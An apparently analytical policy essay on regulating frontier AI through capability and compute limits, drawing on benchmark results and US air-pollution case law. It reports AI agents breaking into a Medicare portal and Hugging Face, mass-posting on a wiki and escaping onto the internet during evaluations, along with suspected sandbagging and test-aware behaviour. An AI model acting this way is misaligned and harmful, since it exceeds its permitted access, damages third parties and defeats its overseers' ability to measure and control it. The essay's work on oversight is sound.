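A model needs software called a harness to give it the task, pass on its actions and manage what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed.

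In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that they fit in its memory.

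| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. The second harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best score compared with $26,000 in the first.

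OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which deleted its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. With two settings changed and no retraining, the model scored 38.3%. Strands Agents claims a larger jump for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this claim deserves caution because the vendor is describing its own product.

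ARC Prize has good reasons to report both scores. The score from a common harness is fairer for comparing companies, and the other score shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator enforcing a capability ceiling needs the second kind of result, because the danger depends on the most that someone could get out of the model.

A capability ceiling would also change the company's incentives. OpenAI looked for the two settings because a low score was embarrassing, but under a ceiling, a low score would keep the company within its permit. Leaving those settings off would have hidden about two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability, and the company could still have truthfully reported that it used the official harness.

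### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra reached this point on three tests, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination). It therefore built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.

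Zero Energy lasted no longer, although AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that a model solved the test the first time the institute used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

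A saturated test can no longer rank the best models, but it can still show that a model has exceeded a limit. If condition (c) named Zero Energy, a perfect score would clearly breach it. But once rivals without a permit were selling models that passed the test, the regulator would face pressure to replace it with a harder one, and might not have one ready. A secret test, such as the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, is harder to train for but also saturates as models improve.

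Harder tests exist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "Elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. A regulator could not safely assume that a model that fails the medium challenges would also fail the hard ones.

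METR has responded to saturation by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend on someone's opinion, which a developer could dispute. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

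### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published results from training meant to stop OpenAI's models from secretly acting against their instructions. The models did so much less often after the training, but their reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The models were experimental versions, so the result does not show how any released model behaves.

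Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. According to OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that the newer model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on some biology tests because it recognised them as tests. He suspects this partly because OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline in some biology scores, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. That conflict is weak evidence of sandbagging, because different testers can get different results for many other reasons.

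A model's awareness that it is being tested is probably a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of a capability ceiling. A model can pass a test of behaviour by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching, but to hide that it exceeds a capability ceiling, it would have to fail on purpose at something it can do. This deliberate failure, called sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating makes it look more capable. A regulator could not assume that the two errors cancel out.

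### What a model gains between tests

A test result applies to one version of a model on one date. AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones again in May, using a version from later in its development, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the success rate had risen from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain this difference. However, the later version also solved a second network, a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved.

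Most internal changes happen in this gap, and outsiders usually see only the released versions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses a METR investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In his reading, progress looks roughly steady in the public models alone, and the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders cannot fully check her reading because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

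### When Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a capability threshold to a model still in development. The company's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, set two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

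In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The conditions don't include a number for "many" or a standard for "well-protected".

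On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then, experts had watched Astra take over a computer through a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system, using previously unknown flaws in both cases.

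The judgement came late in development, since OpenAI said in the same announcement that it planned to release Astra soon. The company's rules require Critical-level safeguards during development, but these announcements don't make clear when Astra first acquired the ability. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on "cannot rule out" without waiting for certainty.

A permit would have to specify which of the two dates counts. In the 25 days between them, the holder of the invented permit could use 60 million chip-hours of its R&D allowance, enough for 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 17% of the ceiling in condition (a). The earlier date seems clearly better, because under the later one a developer could keep training for as long as its evidence stayed inconclusive. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it declared the threshold reached, although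 it says new safety and security requirements were in place first.

### Leaving a wide margin

A regulator could set the legal limit well below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose it wants no model to have a time horizon above 40 hours. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 allows for error in the human times. If horizons double every four months and the regulator tests every three months, a model's horizon could also grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests. The legal limit would then be 40 ÷ (2.3 × 1.7), or about 10 hours.

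This measurement margin would set an honest developer back nearly two doublings, or about eight months of progress. It would cover ordinary errors but not the 24-fold difference in GPT-5.6 Sol's results, so the regulator would still need a firm rule on cheating.

A pass-or-fail test has no scale, so a regulator can't leave a margin by setting the limit at a lower score, but an easier test can serve as an early warning. Mythos Preview solved the easier test, The Last Ones, in April, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, solved Zero Energy. Five months is enough time to tighten security or stop a training run. But AISI also needed five months to build Zero Energy, so a regulator that waited for the warning before starting on its next test would probably be too late.

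### Testing after a fixed amount of training

Tests scheduled by training compute would follow the model's development more closely than tests scheduled by date. For the invented developer's unreleased model, the regulator could require a test after every further 5% of training compute, the same step that would trigger a notice. If the whole R&D allowance went to that model, a test would be due about every five days. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers could run many copies of the test in parallel and finish before the next one was due.

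This would have caught Astra's new abilities earlier if they came from training, but it would miss changes that don't involve training. OpenAI's two settings tripled a score without any. The regulator would therefore also have to require a test whenever the model gained new tools, a better harness or a much larger budget. Frequent testing also makes tests less reliable sooner, because the developer learns more about them each time.

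### Outside testers with the safeguards off

Outside testing addresses the developer's incentive to produce a low score. Testers also need the safeguards switched off, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. AISI tested the Astra models this way, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions and access to its raw reasoning.

Outsiders may know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and accepts that better software or a larger budget could improve them. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness. Such a guide helps, but a developer trying to stay under a limit would have little reason to write a good one. The permit could require testers to use the harness that the developer's own researchers use, and an auditor could check this against the company's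 records.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes. An error in Zero Energy's network gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started from inside. The network also had no human defenders. A developer accused of breaching its permit would raise both points. The result is still informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but both points affect what a pass means. AISI plans to test models starting from inside and from outside the network.

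Different outside testers can also disagree. According to thezvi, Irregular's results show no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. But on Zero Energy, the newer model took about a third as long and cost 40% as much. A permit would have to name one tester or specify how to combine results from several.

An outside evaluator's independence can also be limited. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review led to no changes that it considered problematic, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Safety problems can also interrupt testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own test agents acted against real people. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. A permit that depended on those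 tests would need a rule for interruptions, such as a temporary stop on further training.

### Forecasting the next result

A regulator could also predict from past trends whether a planned change would bring a model near the ceiling. METR did something similar when it judged in advance that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It then checked one of the resulting models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was on trend. It also found no changes to the model's design or training that would affect its judgement of the risk.

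Cyber forecasts did much worse in 2026. AISI kept revising its predictions upward during the year, and progress still exceeded them. Forecasts can also overestimate what AI can do in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in actual research than METR's tests imply, and that the gap is growing. This matters most for a ceiling on research ability, since real research is messier than a test with automatic scoring. It is less reassuring about hacking, where one success in several attempts may be enough to do damage.

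Forecasts are useful for deciding when to test next and how large a margin to leave. They cannot prove a breach, because a developer could fairly object to losing its permit over something its model was only expected to do.

### A capability ceiling compared with a compute limit

Compute use can also be badly mismeasured. In the earlier example, wrong assumptions about the chips made the estimate too low by a factor of about 1.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol's highest and lowest time horizons differed by a factor of 24. The regulator can reduce the compute error by checking the number format and the logs, but better records would not settle whether cheating counts as success.

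But even an accurate count of compute would miss gains from better training methods or a new harness, while a good cyber test measures the ability the regulator is worried about. Each kind of limit covers changes that the other misses, which is a good reason for the invented permit to have both.

Compute and capability limits also differ in when a developer can know that it is about to break them. It can calculate the size of a training run before starting and stop in time, but it may discover a new capability only after the model has it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Punishing a developer for that discovery would discourage thorough testing. A fairer rule would require the developer to stop training the model, restrict its use and notify the regulator as soon as it could no longer rule out a breach. Penalties would apply only if the developer carried on or hid the result.

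## Why regulators refuse flexibility they cannot check

If a regulator can't tell whether the holder of an envelope permit has kept to its limits, it has given up reviewing each change and may have got nothing in return. The argument for refusing such a permit has four premises:

1. An envelope permit replaces the review of each change with a limit.
2. A limit protects the public only if the regulator can detect a breach in time to act, and can prove it.
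3. Regulators cannot yet do this for some of the limits an AI permit would need.
4. An undetected breach could do serious harm.

If all four hold, the regulator should refuse the permit or narrow it to the limits it can check. US courts have considered similar arguments in air pollution cases. They rejected the EPA's record-keeping requirements for factories as too weak in one case, and its monitoring demands on a state as excessive in another.

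### Review of each change also relies on the developer

Reviewing each change may protect the public less than the argument assumes. A developer willing to hide a training run under an envelope permit could also start one without applying for approval under case-by-case review. The tests used in those reviews may be unreliable too, since *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable safety experiments as one of the main challenges for its own approval scheme.

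Even an outside investigation can depend on the company being investigated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of the review. It covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

This objection is sound, but a regulator that must approve each change can at least refuse one when the evidence is poor. Under an envelope permit, the developer can keep making changes even if the evidence doesn't improve.

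A stronger objection is that in the United States today, an envelope permit would not replace any existing review. If the regulator refused the permit, the developer would face no limit, and even a badly checked limit is probably better than none. The argument for refusal therefore holds only where the law already requires approval.

### New York v. EPA

In 2002 the EPA relaxed the test that most factories used to decide whether an alteration needed a permit. Owners had been comparing a plant's past emissions with the most it could emit after the change, but they could now replace that maximum with their own forecast of what the plant would actually emit.

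Suppose a furnace emits 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and could emit 180 after an upgrade. Under the old test, the increase is 80 tons, which is over the 40-ton threshold, so the owner needs a permit. If the owner forecasts that the furnace will emit 120 tons, the increase under the new test is 20 tons, and the owner doesn't need a permit.

The old test needed no records of later emissions, because a furnace cannot emit more than its maximum. The new test depended on whether the forecast came true, yet the EPA required records only if the owner saw a "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase. An owner who saw no such possibility did not have to keep even the data behind the forecast.

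States and environmental groups challenged this exemption, and in 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them. The opinion, published as FindLaw's *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, takes the EPA's defences one by one:

- The EPA argued that the new rule required more records than before from most factories. The court replied that the old test had needed none, and that power plants, which already used forecasts, had previously had to supply at least five years of data to check them.
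- The EPA pointed to its vigorous enforcement, which gave owners a reason to be accurate. The court asked how it could prosecute an owner who had kept no data.
- The EPA's lawyer said inspectors could always visit and ask for information. The court answered that "even inherent authority depends on evidence".
- The EPA said other programmes already collected emissions reports. The court found no explanation of how anyone could trace those figures to a particular change.

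The court also worried about how much judgement went into a forecast. Owners had to estimate emissions from malfunctions and could leave out growth in demand unrelated to the alteration. An owner who guessed low on malfunction emissions or high on unrelated growth could conclude that a significant increase was not reasonably possible.

The judges accepted that factories with little chance of a significant increase might deserve lighter duties, but said the EPA had to explain how it would know which factories those were. They sent the exemption back for the agency to justify or replace.

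In the same judgment, the court upheld plantwide limits, which let a factory make changes freely under one emissions cap. For these limits, the EPA had monitoring rules and a study of six pilot projects with similar permits. The participants emitted 27% to 83% less than their caps allowed, and none exceeded a cap or violated its monitoring requirements. Environmental groups objected that the pilots were shorter than the rule's ten-year term, but the court deferred to the EPA's assessment.

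The case strongly supports the premise that a limit needs evidence of compliance. A developer that decides for itself whether a model has changed enough to report is in much the same position as the exempt factory owner. But the court asked only for a reasoned explanation of how the EPA would find violations, not for perfect enforcement, and the EPA had such an explanation for plantwide limits.

The EPA's point about enforcement is also partly right, because a large penalty can deter cheating even when detection is unlikely. If a secret training run were worth $1 billion to the holder of the invented permit, and the chance of detection and proof were 10%, a fine above $10 billion would make the expected penalty larger than the gain. Without records, though, the chance of proof falls close to zero, and no realistic fine is large enough. A fine also comes too late if the secret model has already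 caused harm.

### Texas v. EPA

Texas adopted its own flexible permits in 1994. The state calculated what each source at a plant would emit with the best available pollution controls and added up the results to get a cap. The owner could change the plant without further review as long as total emissions stayed below the cap.

The governor sent the programme to the EPA for approval that November. The EPA had 18 months to decide but took until July 2010, and it acted then only because industry groups had sued. By the time it rejected the programme, Texas had issued about 140 of these permits, and every plant that held one could face fines no matter how little it emitted.

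The EPA gave three reasons: large plants might use the programme to avoid the stricter federal review, the monitoring and record-keeping rules were inadequate, and the method for calculating caps was unclear. On monitoring, the EPA objected that Texas left the details of each permit to the head of its environmental agency. It also found the rules too vague for two people to apply them and get the same result, and compared them unfavourably with the federal rules for plantwide limits.

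In August 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the refusal by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Jolly (2012) said the EPA had rejected the monitoring rules using standards that do not appear in the Clean Air Act. The agency had not explained how an official's discretion, or a lack of "replicability", would interfere with anything the Act requires. It had also approved nearly identical monitoring rules in other Texas programmes. Only months earlier, it had approved a Georgia plan that let an official exempt small sources from monitoring altogether.

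The EPA had relied on the New York case to argue that a more complex programme needs more detailed requirements. Jolly called this an error, because the problem in New York was that owners could escape review by destroying their data, but Texas required owners to keep enough data at the plant to show continuous compliance.

Judge Higginbotham dissented and would have upheld the refusal because the rules did not clearly keep large plants out of the programme. He said little about monitoring, but he thought the EPA had mentioned the federal rules as an example and had not ordered Texas to copy them. He also pointed out that the dispute no longer mattered much, because Texas had already revised its rules on large plants and had promised to deal with the monitoring complaints in a later rule. In practice, he wrote, the refusal would require Texas to submit revised rules that it had mostly drafted.

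The majority overturned the refusal and sent the programme back to the EPA to reconsider. It found only that the EPA had not tied its objection to the statute, and did not find that the monitoring would catch violations.

Much of the reasoning also depends on the special position of states under the Clean Air Act, which lets a state choose its own methods and allows the EPA only to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A federal AI regulator would not owe a company that deference.

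The case still has two lessons for an AI permit. Legislators should state in the statute that a regulator may refuse a limit it cannot check, so that a court doesn't have to infer it. The regulator should also refuse early, before companies have relied on the permits for years. The EPA's pressure may well have improved the Texas rules, but sixteen years was far too long to leave 140 plants in doubt.

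### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide how much uncertainty was too much, a question neither court had to answer. They were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each country would need to inspect suspicious sites in the other. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

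War on the Rocks stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Science could not settle that question. If one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number would guarantee finding the test.

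The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year banned only the tests that the two governments could check. It left underground tests legal because they were the one category that needed intrusive inspection. A regulator inside one country can instead keep requiring individual review for the changes it cannot check.

This history weakens the premise that some AI limits "fail" a test of checkability, because there is no technical pass mark. Even when the error in a developer's compute report is known to be six percentage points, the regulator still has to decide whether to issue a permit despite it. The regulator should publish the error it will accept, as a number, before it grants the permit. Otherwise it will end up deciding during a dispute with a particular company.

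More checking can also expose legitimate secrets. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking the fermenter has to learn much more about the factory's legitimate business. Data centres fall in between. Even totals of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and anyone who stored them could use better AI to learn more from them later. A regulator therefore cannot always remove its doubts by demanding more data, although the secrets matter less when the inspector isn't a rival government.

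### What OpenAI found out late

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that developers may be slow to learn what their systems have done. The best documented incident took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and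 news of the incident took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI thus made its internal record up to 54 days after the break-in and emailed the agency 83 days after it. In 54 days, the hypothetical fleet could perform almost twice the computation needed to train a model at the permit's FLOP ceiling.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

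In another case, OpenAI did not disclose its agents' behaviour until outsiders had reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The activity had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Fortune reported that the researchers inferred employees had probably noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

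Outside testers have had accidents too. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by others, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

These incidents are good evidence that a permit should not depend on the developer noticing and reporting every problem quickly. They are much weaker evidence about limits on compute. None of them breached a compute limit, and the Medicare break-in took about an hour, while a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Many employees would know about a training run that size, even if the regulator didn't. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it still had usable records of the runs involved, which is the kind of evidence the court wanted in the New York case.

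The incidents are also evidence about whether an undetected breach could do serious harm. The known damage so far is modest. The Medicare portal held only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the incidents show that a model can cause trouble outside the company without going on sale, since an internal research model was behind much of the Hugging Face intrusion.

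The forecast that a future model could do something far worse is reasonable when a model has secretly passed a cyber ceiling or grown well beyond its FLOP limit, but hard to take seriously when a developer has spent 21% of a month's chip-hours on research under a permit that allowed 20%. The argument for refusing flexibility is therefore strongest for limits where a breach can be both large and hidden.

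### Deciding with a margin

A regulator can write a rule that accounts for its uncertainty. Suppose the hypothetical permit limits capabilities R&D to a 20% share, and auditors can measure that share to within six percentage points, on the less favourable reading of Larsen and Dean's estimate. The true share could then be up to six points above or below the reported one.

| Reported share | Possible true share | What the regulator can conclude |
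|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8% to 20% | The developer complied |
| 17% | 11% to 23% | Nothing either way |
| 26% | 20% to 32% | Very probably a breach, but exact compliance is still possible |
| 27% | 21% to 33% | The developer breached the limit |

Reports above 14% and up to 26% are inconclusive. In the hypothetical fleet, that range spans 43 million chip-hours a month, more than half of the R&D allowance.

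The limit's practical effect depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach, it can act only on reports above 26%. A developer that managed to hide the full six points could then use 32% of its chips for capabilities R&D, or 115 million chip-hours a month, and report 26%. If the developer must prove compliance, it has to report 14% or less, and the true share can't exceed 20%, or 72 million chip-hours a month.

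Collecting more reports won't necessarily reduce the error. Averaging twelve reports would shrink the six points to about 1.7 if the errors were random and independent from month to month. But a team that files borderline experiments under customer service in January will probably do the same in February, and averaging doesn't reduce an error that repeats every month.

The unsettled range would work better as a trigger for closer checks. If the developer reports 17% and auditors then examine enough of the log to cut the margin of error to two percentage points, the true share is between 15% and 19%, and no further checks are needed. Penalties would apply only if the new range lay entirely above 20%, or if the developer refused the extra audit.

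The same reasoning can show when a limit is not worth having. With an error of 15 points, the developer would have to report 5% or less, which would leave it almost no useful flexibility. For the FLOP ceiling, an error as large as the one in the earlier estimate, which was 1.6 times too low because of its chip assumptions, would reduce the highest safe report to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The invented developer's unreleased model is already above that, at 3.6 × 10^26. Better records would shrink this error but not the 24-fold disagreement over capability scores, which would reduce a 40-hour ceiling to less than two hours.

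All of this assumes that six points is the largest possible error. Larsen and Dean's figure is an untested estimate, so a regulator should start with a wider margin and narrow it as audits produce evidence.

### Options short of refusal

Lowering the limit is the simplest alternative to refusal. If the permit made any report above 14% a breach, the regulator could prove the breach from the developer's own report. But an honest developer would lose research time that it would have used lawfully.

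A shorter term limits how much damage a hidden breach can do before the permit comes up for renewal, provided the renewal includes a proper inspection. A developer that hides six points for a year gains enough chip time for about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 9.3 × 10^25 in a three-month term. Short terms also make permits less attractive. The EPA chose ten years for plantwide limits partly because it thought five would not give companies enough certainty to justify setting one up. AI developers change their plans much faster than factories do, so a term of three or six months may still be worthwhile for them.

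The regulator could also require notice before certain changes. Under the invented permit, the developer might have to announce any training run above 10^25 FLOP ten days in advance, but would not need approval. A run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a developer within its allowance could start and finish at most ten a month, few enough for a small office to read the notices. An unannounced run would itself be a breach, so an inspector who found one could prove a violation without measuring the developer's R&D share. But the developer would have to reveal its plans earlier, and might split its runs to stay under the threshold.

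Flexibility could lapse automatically when monitoring breaks. If more than 2% of the month's chip-hours had no usable logs, the hypothetical developer would need approval for each change until it repaired the logging. That 2% is about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly one of the announced runs. The threat is credible because the regulator only has to show that logs are missing. The developer should get a few days' grace, since an ordinary software fault could otherwise stop its research.

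The air cases suggest two further options. Jolly noted that the EPA might have approved the Texas programme conditionally, on a promise to adopt specific measures within a year. An AI regulator could similarly start by allowing changes under a cap on total chips, then add freedom under an R&D share once the developer's log had passed an audit. The pilot projects in the New York case are an even better model. A few volunteer developers could operate under trial permits while auditors planted false entries in their logs, with senior management's consent, to measure how many the checks caught before the regulator relied on them.

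These measures work better together. A shorter term makes a wide margin more tolerable, and advance notice gives auditors something definite to look for. But none of them helps much against a hidden data centre, and a regulator that seriously suspected one would be right to refuse the permit outright.

### What refusal costs

Where the law requires approval, refusing an envelope permit means that every change must wait for its own approval. This delays harmless updates and can delay safety fixes. If the invented developer discovered in March that its coding model was deleting security logs, it would need approval for the retraining to stop this. A regulator could exempt urgent repairs, but someone would have to decide which repairs count as urgent. Reviewing routine fine-tuning also leaves the regulator's staff less time for the few changes that matter.

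The EPA concluded that flexible air permits led factories to cut emissions voluntarily, to leave room under their caps for later expansion. An AI developer would likewise save compute, but by finding more efficient training methods, which could make its models more capable within the same cap. The main argument for flexible AI permits therefore has to be that they are faster and save the regulator time.

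### Limits in US law

Congress would have to act before any US agency could run such a system. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier AI development in general. Courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Such deference helped save the ten-year term for plantwide limits in the New York case. An AI regulator could not count on that deference, which is another reason to write the power to refuse uncheckable limits into the statute.

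The regulator would also have to give reasons for its numbers. A court can overturn a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. A six-point margin backed by a published audit would be much easier to defend than one backed by a general statement that AI is hard to monitor.

Making rules takes time as well. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review of an important rule, 30 to 60 days for public comments and up to 90 days for a second review. Together, these steps could take 210 to 240 days, not including drafting. If training efficiency triples every year, then after 240 days a FLOP ceiling would allow a model that would have needed about twice as much compute at the start. Congress could shorten the process. The regulator could also put the margins and monitoring methods into each permit,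 as Texas did, and keep the general rule short.

Free speech is the least predictable problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on either. If a court treated AI development as protected speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government must justify any refusal.

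A regulator might not be able to justify refusing flexibility just by saying that it cannot check compliance. It would probably have to show how large the measurement error is and what a developer could hide within it. That burden conflicts with a rule that makes the developer prove compliance.

These safeguards may be unnecessary for rules that apply regardless of what anyone is saying. A FLOP ceiling looks like such a rule because it treats a poetry model and a hacking model alike. A limit on capabilities R&D is more open to challenge because whether it applies depends on what the research is about.
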